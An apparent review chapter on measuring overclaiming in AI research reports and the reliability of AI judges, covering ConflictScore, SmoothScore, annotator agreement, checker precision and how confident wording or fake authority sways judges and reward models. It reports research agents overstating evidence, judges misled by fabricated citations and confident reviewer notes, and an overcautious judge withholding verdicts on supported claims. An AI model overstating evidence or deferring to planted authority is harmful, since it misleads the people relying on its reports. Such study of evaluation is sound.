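The claim about the seizure drug passes a source-by-source check because each trial supports a different part of it. Disagreement between sources can also let an overclaim pass. New evidence can remove the warrant for a claim, even though it cannot undo a logical entailment. A small trial may justify saying that a drug works, but that statement would no longer be justified if two larger trials found no effect. A checker that accepts a claim as soon as any document supports it will miss the two larger trials.

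Sources can also support a claim together when none supports it alone. For example, no single trial report supports the statement that trials in three countries found the same effect, but three reports together may.

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, designed a measure for disagreement between sources. A model splits an answer into $n$ claims and labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each one. If $D_i^+$ is the set of documents that support claim $i$ and $D_i^-$ the set that contradict it, the two scores are

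$$\text{CS-C} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,|D_i^+|>0 \text{ and } |D_i^-|>0\,\big], \qquad \text{CS-R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|D_i^-|}{|D_i^+|+|D_i^-|}.$$

CS-C is the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict. CS-R is the average share of contradicting documents among those that support or contradict a claim. Lower scores are better. In one example, documents conflict on four of an answer's six claims, so its CS-C is 0.67. Its CS-R is 0.38. FActScore would give the same answer a perfect 1.0, because at least one document supports each claim. CS-C cannot replace an ordinary check, because it does not count claims that every document contradicts.

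With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the labeller, the method found 90 per cent of the conflicts in a test set of 2,293 claims and reported a false conflict for about 2 per cent of the rest. Most of the claims without a conflict were easy to judge, because they came with one supporting document and two from unrelated questions. The test set also included real web pages on contested questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. On those questions, the method reported a false conflict for 16 per cent of the claims that had none.

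ConflictScore is less suited to overclaims that no source contradicts. It counts a document as supporting a claim even if the document supports only part of the claim. This credits answers that present both sides, but it also passes claims broader than any of their sources. For example, a trial in children and a trial in young adults would both count as support for "the drug prevents seizures at every age". Singha Roy and colleagues object that a claim can have the support of every cited document and still omit the limits those documents place on it.

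The method also treats all sources as equally reliable. In one test, the correct answer was that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum, but not chewing it. A model that had chosen this answer switched to the wrong one after learning that its sources conflicted, because several authoritative-looking pages said it was illegal to chew gum.

Labelling each document separately is more expensive than showing a model all of them at once, but Liu, Halfaker and colleagues warn that models shown everything together tend to merge or overlook contradictory details. In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, Kurfali and Östling hid three incompatible answers in long documents. The models almost always chose one answer confidently, without signalling any uncertainty.

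### SmoothScore, step by step

Singha Roy and colleagues call an overclaim of this kind "smoothing". A smoothed claim draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence. Some of that evidence supports at least part of the conclusion, but the whole conclusion is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. Their method, SmoothScore, measures smoothing in five steps. GPT-5 mini carries out the first four and GPT-5 the last.

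1. Extract the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, in the report's own words and with their hedges.
2. Search the full text of every cited document twice for each conclusion. A "support agent" collects findings that favour it, and a "skeptic agent" collects findings that contradict or limit it.
3. Identify the aspects of the conclusion that the documents discuss, such as performance or cost, and merge duplicates.
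4. Assign each finding to an aspect, so that evidence for and against the same point is together.
5. Give the conclusion a score from 1 to 5 according to the smallest repair that would make it faithful to the evidence.

| Score | Smallest repair needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat that leaves the conclusion essentially unchanged |
| 3 | Change the scope, comparison, cause or level of confidence |
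| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially or present the evidence as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

A score of 3 or more means the claim is materially overstated. The judge has instructions to consider what kind of claim the objections could defeat rather than count them, since a search for objections will nearly always produce some. Examples of a method failing do not refute a claim that the method can work, but one sound counterexample refutes a claim that it always works.

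One report predicts that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards will become "a mainstream component" of training for reasoning models. This technique rewards a model when its answer passes a check run by a program. The two searches found 61 items in favour of the claim and 77 against, but it scored only 2. Most of the objections concerned limits, such as tasks for which no reliable check exists, and a technique can be mainstream without suiting every task. The judge recommended adding those limits to the claim but did not reject the prediction.

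### Results for seven research systems

Singha Roy and colleagues scored reports by seven systems on 125 questions from four datasets. They chose questions that require combining several sources. The ranges below give each system's lowest and highest results across the four datasets.

| System | Documents per report | Claims scored 3 or more | Claims scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 10–20 | 24.8–27.4% | 1.2–2.8% |
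| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 9–15 | 22.7–31.6% | 1.9–4.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 19–31 | 44.7–54.0% | 2.7–8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 19–32 | 46.1–59.5% | 5.4–9.1% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 14–18 | 58.8–68.5% | 7.1–13.1% |
| QUEST (open) | 9–11 | 55.2–73.0% | 11.6–23.0% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 31–49 | 85.0–93.4% | 22.5–35.4% |

Even the best systems materially overstated about a quarter of their main conclusions. Gemini Deep Research materially overstated nearly all of its own, and it used the most documents and wrote the longest reports. Condensing more material may make overstatement more likely, but QUEST did badly with few documents. Within a single system, reports that cited more documents scored barely worse.

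The judge was within one point of a human annotator on 93 per cent of the claims they both scored, but the ranking of developers is less certain because the two best systems and all the models in the scoring pipeline are from OpenAI. Judges from Google and Anthropic ranked Luna, DR Tulu and Gemini in the same order as GPT-5 did, but that check included no reports by Claude.

One of three recurring patterns in the overstated claims is "unsupported composition", in which an agent joins separate findings into a conclusion that none of them tested. For example, one report says that using three computation-saving techniques together "ensures" that very large models stay fast. Each technique can save computation in some settings, but each has drawbacks, and the cited evidence doesn't cover all three together. The claim about the seizure drug has the same fault, which a checker that splits claims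 into parts is likely to miss. This fault also falls outside the five axes of claim strength.

"Scope expansion" means presenting a result from one setting as a general rule. For example, a report says that models based on self-attention, the mechanism behind transformers, need substantially fewer parameters and are less prone to overfitting. The evidence shows only that some vision transformers did well with less training computation in particular comparisons. These models often have as many parameters as the alternatives or more, and they can overfit more when data are scarce.

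In "premature closure", an agent treats a partial answer as final. One claim, which scored 5, was that a method for training a shared model across institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences in their data. According to the sources, the method reduces the problem, but its performance still gets worse as the differences grow.

The wording of the question can also lead an agent to overstate its evidence. An agent may drop qualifications to justify its choice if it is asked which of two approaches is more promising and why. It may also generalise from a single finding when asked for an overview of a topic.

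### Unread sources and missing instructions

Agents may leave out limitations because they have not read them. On ResearcherBench, the largest of the four datasets, Luna opened in full only 19 per cent of the pages it cited. For the rest, it relied on search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. Sonnet 5 opened 2 per cent in full, but its search tool also returns page content in encrypted form, so outsiders cannot tell how much of each page it saw.

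QUEST opened 74 per cent of its cited pages on the same dataset, but 55 per cent of its claims were still materially overstated. A separate model reads each page for QUEST and returns only the parts relevant to a stated goal, so it could easily leave out limitations stated on the page.

To test the causes directly, Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 rewrite their reports on 61 questions. In some versions, the model received the full text of the documents it had originally cited, with web search turned off. In some, it also received calibration instructions to state the conditions of each result, report disagreements, avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion than the sources establish, and use conclusive language only when the sources warrant it.

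| Condition | Luna, claims scored 3 or more | Sonnet 5, claims scored 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29.4% | 60.9% |
| Web search and calibration instructions | 25.7% | 44.2% |
| Full documents | 23.4% | 50.7% |
| Full documents and calibration instructions | 12.1% | 25.1% |

Together, the documents and instructions cut the share of materially overstated claims from 61 to 25 per cent for Sonnet 5 and from 29 to 12 per cent for Luna. Each reduction was larger than the sum of the two separate effects. This makes sense because a model can only report a limitation that is in its input, and may still leave it out unless given a reason to mention it. The new reports were 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as the originals, so the improvement did not come just from writing less.

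The instructions closely match the three patterns that SmoothScore penalises, so the gain might be smaller on a different measure. Some of the improved claims also differ in substance. One original report, on how a model can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, says that protection for important parameters should be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen", which scored 4. The new version scored 1, but it lists freezing among the acceptable methods, so the improvement came from changing the recommendation as well as its confidence.

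Liu, Halfaker and colleagues had much less success with instructions, although their models were also given the relevant passages. Three models wrote reports on 100 contested topics. Detailed instructions to hedge, name sources and note conflicts lowered GPT-5.4 mini's share of claims in conflict only slightly, from 51.3 to 50.2 per cent, and Qwen3 32B's share rose from 53.9 to 55.8 per cent.

Claim splitting may explain much of the difference. If a report describes one study that found a benefit and another that did not, ConflictScore can split the sentence into two one-sided claims and count both as conflicts, even though the report is balanced. SmoothScore keeps the conclusion and its qualification together, so stating the disagreement can improve a report's score.

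## Human agreement and the cost of a checker's errors

The overclaim rates for research agents come from an AI judge, so they are only as reliable as that judge. Singha Roy and colleagues checked theirs by having two people score the same 73 claims. The first annotator agreed with the judge on about 62 per cent of the claims it scored 3 or more, meaning materially overstated. The two annotators themselves gave identical scores to only 58 per cent of the claims. No judge can match both people when they disagree, so a judge's agreement with people means little unless we also know how often people agree with each other.

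### How far people agree

The table lists agreement figures for tasks similar to detecting overclaiming. One figure comes from *StatefulDiscovery* (2026), a paper on AI systems that form scientific claims from data, in which two annotators rated how well the evidence supported each claim.

| Source | Who is compared | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (ForceBench) | Two research assistants, 433 proposed pairs | Whether to accept the pair | Kappa 0.78 |
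| Singha Roy and colleagues (SmoothScore) | Two annotators, 73 claims | Overstatement, from 1 to 5 | 58% exact, 96% within one point |
| *StatefulDiscovery* | Two annotators, 120 claims | Support from the evidence, from 1 to 5 | 96.6% within one point |
| Belem and colleagues | 129 people, 240 pairs of texts | Which text is more certain | Alpha about 0.25 |
| Wührl and colleagues | Pairs of annotators | Causal strength of a reported finding | Kappa 0.21 |
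| *RIGOURATE* | A panel of models against two people, 30 claims | Overstatement, from 1 to 5 | Alpha 0.62 |

Two people who label at random will still agree some of the time, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. ForceBench accepted about 65 per cent of the proposed pairs in its final count. If each assistant accepted that share and rejected the rest, they would agree by chance on 0.65² + 0.35², or about 55 per cent. A kappa of 0.78 would then mean they agreed on about 90 per cent.

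Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. With $D_o$ for the disagreement observed and $D_e$ for the disagreement expected by chance,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Alpha can handle many raters and missing ratings, and it can count a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 3 and 4. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) notes that alpha also depends on the kind of scale, so the same ratings can produce different values.

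The figures in the table can't be ranked. ForceBench's assistants could see a suggested answer for every pair, while Belem and colleagues' annotators had none. *RIGOURATE*'s alpha measures agreement between models and people, not between the two people.

Agreement "within one point" is also easier to reach than it looks. On the largest dataset in the SmoothScore study, Claude Sonnet 5's claims mostly scored 2 or 3. Two people drawing scores at random from that distribution would match exactly 38 per cent of the time and be within one point of each other 80 per cent of the time. The annotators were within one point 96 per cent of the time. Their kappa on the most important question, whether a claim scores 3 or more, was 0.62.

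Kappa, by contrast, can understate agreement when one label is rare. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a paper on grading AI answers, reports a kappa of 0.41 for a yes-or-no question that annotators answered "yes" 11.8 per cent of the time. They must have agreed on about 88 per cent of the items, but two people who each answered "yes" at that rate would agree on 79 per cent by chance. Overclaims are rare in careful writing, so annotators checking for them may agree fairly well even if kappa is low.

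### Whether there is always one right answer

Developers usually treat disagreement among raters as noise and take a majority vote or an average. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested that practice on five NLI datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI. For each pair of sentences, 50 people moved a slider to show how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. Excluding unreliable raters left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

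Ratings would form a single bell curve if they were one right answer plus noise, and two humps if readers interpreted the sentences in two different ways. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted both kinds of curve to most of the ratings for each pair of sentences, then checked which better predicted ten held-back ratings. For most pairs, neither did better. When one did, it was nearly always the curve with several humps, so a new group of readers would divide in much the same way. For such a pair, an average of "slightly likely" may describe nobody's opinion. The disagreements also persisted when raters saw more context.

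This result applies only partly to overclaims. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski deliberately kept their instructions light because they wanted to know what people infer without guidance. Whether evidence warrants a claim is a narrower question, and written rules can settle some of the disputes, such as a rule that annotators ignore outside knowledge. ForceBench's assistants had such rules and agreed well, although Wang and colleagues had also picked passages whose limits were easy to see.

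In a smaller check by Belem and colleagues, three of the researchers compared 150 pairs of sentences. They agreed well (kappa about 0.74) when a model had rewritten one sentence to be more or less certain, but poorly (about 0.22) when it was supposed to keep the certainty the same. Part of that gap may be the rare-label effect, since most pairs in the second group should get the same label. Still, people seem to recognise a dropped hedge much more reliably than a slight shift of tone in a paraphrase.

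Annotators can persistently disagree even when only one side is right. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes a natural language inference task where annotators disagreed because some had trouble imagining a different scenario, though only one label was typically correct. The same problem probably often affects judgments of causal overclaims. A reader who can't think of another explanation for an association will accept the causal claim, and most other readers may do the same. It is therefore more useful to ask a dissenting annotator for a realistic case where the evidence holds but the claim is false than to count votes.

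### Matching the average reader

To compare their judge with individual readers, Belem and colleagues calculated how closely each annotator's answers followed the mean of everyone else's. They used Kendall's tau, which measures how closely the orders of two sets of ratings match, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. The average annotator scored 0.34 and the judge 0.47.

A judge can agree with readers more often than they agree with each other, even if it understands the texts no better than they do. Suppose 60 per cent of readers think text A is more certain and 40 per cent choose text B. Two readers picked at random agree 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A judge that always gives the majority's answer agrees with a random reader 60 per cent of the time, because its answers don't vary the way individual readers' answers do. It would still share any mistake the majority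 makes.

The same effect may explain a result in *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports. An AI judge agreed with human reviewers about correctness (weighted kappa 0.52) more than the reviewers agreed with each other (0.35). So a judge that does better than the average individual can reasonably replace one annotator, but it hasn't been shown to replace a panel. Panels are much more consistent than individuals. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, single grades had an alpha of 0.57, while panel averages had a reliability of 0.80 on a different measure.

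Panels of models need the same scrutiny. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) had seven language models rate how strong a causal claim each statement made. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.56, below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance. Agreement was slightly higher, at 0.66, when the models rated what kind of causal evidence the method could provide.

The fairest standard for a judge is how well people agree with each other on the same items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 studies in which people had labelled texts, and found that models agreed with people less on the tasks where people agreed less with each other. A low score may therefore come from the task as well as from the judge. In *StatefulDiscovery*, the judge was within one point of the two annotators' average on 86.4 per cent of claims, while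 the annotators were within one point of each other on 96.6 per cent. The judge's typical error was also larger (0.63 points against 0.39). An average is normally easier to match than a single person's rating, so this judge was clearly worse than the experts at rating evidence.

### Too cautious and not cautious enough

Two judges with similar overall accuracy can make opposite mistakes. *DEEPSCIVERIFY* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 565 claims taken from sentences that cite research. The models read each claim with the abstract of a paper and answered "supports", "contradicts" or "not enough information".

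GPT-5.4 tended to withhold judgment when an abstract was even mildly incomplete. It correctly labelled 81 per cent of the claims without enough information but only 62 per cent of the supported ones, and it marked a third of the supported claims "not enough information". Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly labelled 81 per cent of the supported claims but only 56 per cent of those without enough information, and it marked another 34 per cent of that second group as supported. GPT-4, a much older model, had the most even results, at 81 and 74 per cent.

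If used to find overclaims, GPT-5.4 would raise more false alarms and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would miss more overclaims. Some of GPT-5.4's apparent errors may be defensible, because a citing sentence can include details that appear only in the full paper. The choice of labels also affects which model looks best. When Sadeghi and colleagues removed the claims without enough information from the final test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 93.2 per cent, because those claims had been its main weakness.

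Too much caution can be just as damaging as too little. In *CalBrief*, Fu, Kang and Zhao (2026) collected 96 conclusions about 16 sets of AI papers. Human reviewers confirmed that the evidence was moderate for 61 and weak for 35. Two annotators agreed on all 12 ratings that both checked, but 12 is too few to show much. Under the guidelines, a conclusion that stays within what a benchmark measured doesn't lose strength just because nobody has tested the method in real use.

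In the system that Fu and colleagues built, a language model listed the gaps in each set of papers, and a fixed policy turned them into a rating. The possible ratings included "moderate", "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence". The policy downgraded 59 of the 61 conclusions that should have been rated "moderate" and got only three of the 96 ratings right. Rating everything "moderate" would have got 61 right. The policy mistakenly treated limited claims as unsupported. A claim that method A beat method B on a benchmark needs no evidence from hospitals or offices, because it is only about the benchmark.

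The two extra labels also lowered the scores of ordinary models. When GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash rated the same conclusions without the policy, their average F1 fell from 0.53 with two labels to 0.22 with four. Much of this fall comes from the scoring, which marked every "uncertain" as wrong because the human ratings had only two levels. Counting both extra labels as "weak" raised Claude Sonnet's best score to 0.65, above its 0.56 with two labels, but the other two models did not gain. This conversion would not help the policy, because the 59 downgraded conclusions would all still be rated "weak".

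### How many flags are right

Suppose a checker catches 80 per cent of overclaims and wrongly flags 10 per cent of warranted claims. The share of its flags that are correct depends on how common overclaims are.

| Among 1,000 claims | 250 overclaims | 50 overclaims |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaims caught | 200 | 40 |
| Overclaims missed | 50 | 10 |
| False alarms | 75 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are right | 200 ÷ 275 = 73% | 40 ÷ 135 = 30% |

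With $\pi$ for the share of claims that are overclaims, $s$ for the share of them that the checker catches and $f$ for its false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Both rates of overclaiming are realistic. SmoothScore's rate for the best research agents was about 25 per cent, and about 6 per cent of the accurately quoted claims in the clinical answers went beyond their quotations in strength or scope. The same checker is used in both columns, with a balanced accuracy of 85 per cent. On a benchmark like ForceBench, where half the claims are overclaims, 89 per cent of its flags would be right, which would lead a developer to greatly overestimate its usefulness on careful writing. If only 50 claims in 1,000 were overclaims, the checker would need to cut its false-alarm rate from 10 to about 1.6 per cent for 73 per cent of its flags to be right.

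In SmoothScore's own results, a person confirmed 62 per cent of the judge's flags, but that figure came from a mixed sample of claims. The share of correct flags is probably lower for the systems that overstate least, so their true rate of overstatement could be below a quarter, unless the judge misses enough overclaims to offset its false alarms.

Whether 30 per cent is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged claims. If an editor reads them all, the editor checks 135 claims instead of 1,000 and still sees 40 of the 50 overclaims, which is worthwhile for most editors. If a program automatically weakens every flagged claim, it repairs 40 overclaims but spoils 95 sound claims, which is worthwhile only if an overclaim does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a needlessly weakened claim (95 ÷ 40). If 250 of the 1,000 claims are overclaims, the program repairs 200 and spoils 75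 sound claims, so it is worthwhile even if an overclaim does only half as much harm as a needlessly weakened claim.

A checker that gives a probability can use these costs directly. If a missed overclaim costs $M$ and a false alarm costs $F$, flagging a claim with probability $p$ of being an overclaim is worthwhile when $pM > (1-p)F$, or

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If missing an overclaim is four times as bad as flagging a sound claim, the checker should flag any claim to which it gives more than a 20 per cent chance of being an overclaim. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, so that about one in five of the claims given 20 per cent are overclaims.

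### Scoring understatement

A writer who hedges everything will pass any test that penalises only overclaims. Suppose a large, well-run trial finds that a drug reduces strokes by 30 per cent, and a summary says that the drug "may affect the risk of stroke in some patients". The trial supports that sentence, so even a perfect judge of support would pass it, although someone deciding whether to take the drug would learn almost nothing from it.

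Better judging of support can't fix this, because weakening a claim never reduces its support, so the emptiest claim will always be among the highest scoring. A tester needs to ask separately whether the claim says as much as the evidence allows. The tester could add a third version, weaker than the warranted claim, to each ForceBench pair and have the judge choose the version that best matches the evidence. ForceBench's warrant prompt already has the judge write the strongest warranted claim, so a developer could also check whether a writer's sentence is stronger or weaker than that claim.

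Overstatements and understatements need separate counts, because they can cancel out in an average. In Belem and colleagues' study, models told to preserve certainty when paraphrasing still changed it in about 40 per cent of the findings, but subtracting the decreases from the increases would have shown almost no problem. Human writers also understate findings, as in many of the press releases in Wright and Augenstein's data.

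### Abstaining and asking a person

A checker can also decline to decide. Its performance then has two measures, coverage (the share of claims it answers) and selective accuracy (the share of those answers that are right). It can reach very high selective accuracy by answering only the easy claims, so neither figure means much alone.

Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, built a fact-checking agent that could answer "uncertain". It used GPT-5.4 with web search, academic search and the ability to run code. On 95 claims, it left six undecided and got two of the other 89 wrong, an accuracy of 97.8 per cent. The same model with web search alone, and no option to abstain, got two of all 95 wrong, an accuracy of 97.9 per cent.

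Abstaining therefore gave people six more claims to check without reducing the number of mistakes. This doesn't show that abstention is useless, because the sample is small, the claims were easy for these models, and the test was about whether claims were true, not whether the evidence supported them. A developer should also make the checker answer the claims it abstained on. If it gets most of them right, it is abstaining on the wrong claims. Yang points out that five of the six undecided claims relied on web pages or similar sources, but so did most of the claims that the agent answered.

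An "uncertain" label can mean either that the evidence doesn't settle the claim or that the checker can't tell what the evidence supports. In the first case, the claim is an overclaim if the writer stated it flatly, and the checker should flag it. In the second, someone else should review the claim. Using one label for both either sends clear overclaims to human review or counts unclear cases as the writer's errors.

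Retrieving more evidence can sometimes settle a claim without human review. Sadeghi and colleagues designed a two-stage system in which GPT-5.4 first judges each claim from the abstract alone. If it answers "not enough information", the system retrieves passages from the full paper and GPT-4 makes the final decision. The system settled 67 per cent of claims from the abstract and scored 86.7 per cent on the final test, compared with 82.2 per cent for GPT-4 using abstracts alone. With about 90 test claims, that is a gain of about four claims. A claim that GPT-5.4 wrongly accepts never reaches the second stage, so the design does more to prevent false alarms than to catch missed overclaims.

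People are likely to disagree about the remaining claims, so one person's answer may not settle them. Two reviewers can work independently and then compare reasons. If they still disagree about whether "reduces" is too strong, the writer can often satisfy both without adding another "may" by stating the result itself, such as the size of the difference and the group in which the trial found it.

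## How confident wording affects AI judges

A summary can say that a drug "may reduce strokes" or that it "reduces strokes", and an AI judge should choose between them based on the evidence. But if the judge treats a hedge as a sign of a weak answer, it will favour overclaims whatever the evidence is. Several studies since 2024 have reported a preference of this kind, but they measured three different things.

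- **Hedging penalty:** the judge gives a correct answer a lower mark because it contains a hedge.
- **Tie-breaking:** the judge sees two equally correct answers and picks the more confident one.
- **Override:** the judge picks a confident wrong answer over a hedged right one.

An AI judge may prefer confident wording when two answers are equally correct, yet still reject a confident answer that is wrong. For example, if the question is which planet is the largest, a judge may prefer "Jupiter" to "I think it's Jupiter" but reject "definitely Saturn" every time. A preference for confident wording between equally correct answers is therefore weak evidence of how often such wording leads a judge to miss an error.

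### EMBER

The best-known evidence comes from EMBER, a benchmark that Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* Its first part has 2,000 AI-written answers to factual questions, each with a reference answer and a human verdict. GPT-4o added a phrase of certainty ("I am confident") or uncertainty ("I'm not sure") to each answer without changing its content, and five AI judges marked each version correct or incorrect. In the second part, the judges chose between a right and a wrong response to each of 823 instructions, with different combinations of these phrases added to the two responses.

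| Judge | Correct answers accepted: plain | With certainty phrase | With uncertainty phrase | Right response chosen: both plain | Right one uncertain, wrong one certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 75.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 88.8% |
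| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 90.3% |

The first three columns of results are for answers that GPT-4 wrote. GPT-4o had a hedging penalty of 19 points on these answers, but in the paired test the wording lowered its score by only three points. It often marked a hedged answer incorrect when judging it alone, but seldom chose a confident wrong answer over it. Llama 3 8B did badly on both tests, and GPT-4 Turbo had no hedging penalty on these answers.

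Phrases of certainty did not help an answer either. Most judges preferred plain statements to emphatic ones, and emphatic ones to hedged ones. A typical overclaim is a plain statement ("reduces strokes") rather than an emphatic one ("undoubtedly reduces strokes"), so a judge that penalizes words like "undoubtedly" would still have no reason to mark it down.

The phrases barely affected people's judgments. Nine annotators, split into three groups, judged 100 answers, with each group seeing one of the three versions. They were 87.3 per cent accurate on plain and emphatic answers and 87.0 per cent accurate on hedged ones. The phrases had a much larger effect when an AI judge compared two models. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's responses to GPT-3.5's in 58.6 per cent of cases, but in only 22.8 per cent after Lee and colleagues added expressions of uncertainty to GPT-4o's.

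However, some of the uncertain phrases can also make an answer unclear. Lee and colleagues took their phrases from a list of those that language models use most, and "seems unlikely", "I don't know" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer" make up about 21 per cent of the uncertain ones. A judge could reasonably read "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but it is Rick" as a refusal or a contradiction. Part of the measured penalty may therefore be for unclear answers rather than for hedging.

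### A penalty that disappeared

Datta and Baitalik's retest, *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (2026), ran into a similar problem and fixed it. It began with a pilot of 80 answers to five questions, in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). The judge, GPT-4o mini, accepted 19 of the 20 correct confident answers (95 per cent) but only 12 of the 20 correct hedged ones (60 per cent).

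Reading through the errors, they found that some templates for hedged answers, especially the Hindi ones, were unnatural or ambiguous. They rewrote the templates and expanded the test to 320 questions and 5,120 answers. The hedging penalty then disappeared, with the judge accepting 99.84 per cent of the correct confident answers and 99.92 per cent of the correct hedged ones.

The judge also compared answers in pairs, and could call a tie.

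| Pair of answers | Chose the confident answer | Chose the hedged answer | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged one right, confident one wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The judge almost always preferred the confident answer when both answers were correct, but almost never preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged correct one. It could call a tie, and did so in 89 per cent of the pairs where both answers were wrong. When it did choose between two wrong answers, it picked the confident one about four times as often as the hedged one. Those 116 choices are harder to defend than the 1,276 between correct answers, because a wrong answer is better with a hedge.

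The retest does not refute EMBER. It used milder hedges, such as "I think" and "probably", and tested one older judge with one prompt. The questions had short answers, and the judge could compare them with a reference answer, so it had little to get wrong. Datta and Baitalik add that a plain sentence looks more like the reference, so the judge may have been rewarding the expected format rather than confidence. But the pilot shows how a few bad sentences can produce a 35-point bias.

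### Without a reference answer

The hedging penalty also appears in job interviews, where questions have no reference answer. For *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) wrote a hedged and a confident answer, with the same content, to each of 100 common interview questions. Seven language models scored the answers one at a time on a five-point scale, then decided whether the candidate should advance. Hedged answers averaged 2.610, about 20 per cent lower than the confident answers' 3.276. (The paper gives a figure of 25.6 per cent, which is close to how much higher the confident answers scored than the hedged ones.) All seven models preferred the confident style.

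Kharchenko and colleagues chose hedges meant to reflect a way of speaking and avoided any that would suggest the candidate didn't know the subject. They were concerned about hedging partly because women hedge slightly more than men in interviews (22.1 against 20.3 hedges per thousand words, in research they cite). An employer could justify some difference in scores on the grounds that interviews also assess clear communication. But the models also criticized the answers for missing detail more often when they were hedged (in 60 of 66 interviews, against 53 of 66), even though the detail was the same.

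Reward models also score answers one at a time without a reference. They are models trained on people's preferences to give an answer a single number, which developers then use to train other models, with consequences described later. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, set out how such a model should rank four versions of an answer. With $C$ for a correct answer, $I$ for an incorrect one and $U$ for added uncertainty, the scores should satisfy

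$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I).$$

One study tested five reward models on four sets of questions, hedging some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A judge that penalises overclaims should score a hedged answer, right or wrong, above a wrong answer stated flatly. The models did not do this reliably. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a major leaderboard for reward models, scored a hedged wrong answer above the same answer stated flatly in only 2.4 per cent of cases. It scored a hedged right answer above a flat wrong one in only 46.3 per cent. Across the five models, hedging the right answer reduced how often it beat a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

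Overrides were common in these reward models and nearly absent in GPT-4o mini. The models differ, but they also had different information. A judge given the reference answer can check a response against it, while a reward model has to rely on what it learned in training, and wording has more influence when that isn't enough to determine correctness.

### Confident errors and stronger judges

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, directly tested whether three more recent models would prefer a wrong answer because of how it was written. They used 500 pairs of answers to questions on which people often hold false beliefs. The wrong answer in each pair used phrases such as "It is definitively established that", while the right one used phrases such as "It is possible that". In a separate test, they added made-up citations, institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong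 answer and left the right one plain.

| Judge | Chose the right answer: confidence test | Authority test | Length test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% | 94.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% | 95.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% | 76.4% |

Yin and colleagues do not report how the judges did on the same pairs without the added wording, so some of the errors may have other causes. Even so, confident wording misled Opus 4.6 in at most 1 per cent of the pairs and the other two judges in at most 8 per cent. Fake authority was a much larger problem. Opus 4.6 made 106 errors on the authority test but only five on the confidence test, which drew on the same dataset, so ordinary mistakes probably explain few of the 106.

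### Authority, length and fluency

Studies of confidence often change several things at once. Rewriting an answer to sound more confident may also make it longer, smoother or more scholarly, and AI judges do not react to all of these changes in the same way.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of confidence and claimed authority separately. AI judges assessed the work of AI agents, and could run code and inspect files to check it. Before judging, they received a short note from a supposed reviewer. The note influenced them most when it said "definitely", less when it said "likely", and least when it said "might". At the same level of confidence, a note from a supposed domain expert had more influence than one from a supposed earlier AI judge. A false note from a confident expert overturned up to 40 per cent of a judge's correct verdicts, while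 an offhand remark by someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work overturned about 10 per cent. Confidence and authority therefore each have a separate effect, at least when they appear in a comment on the work rather than in the work itself.

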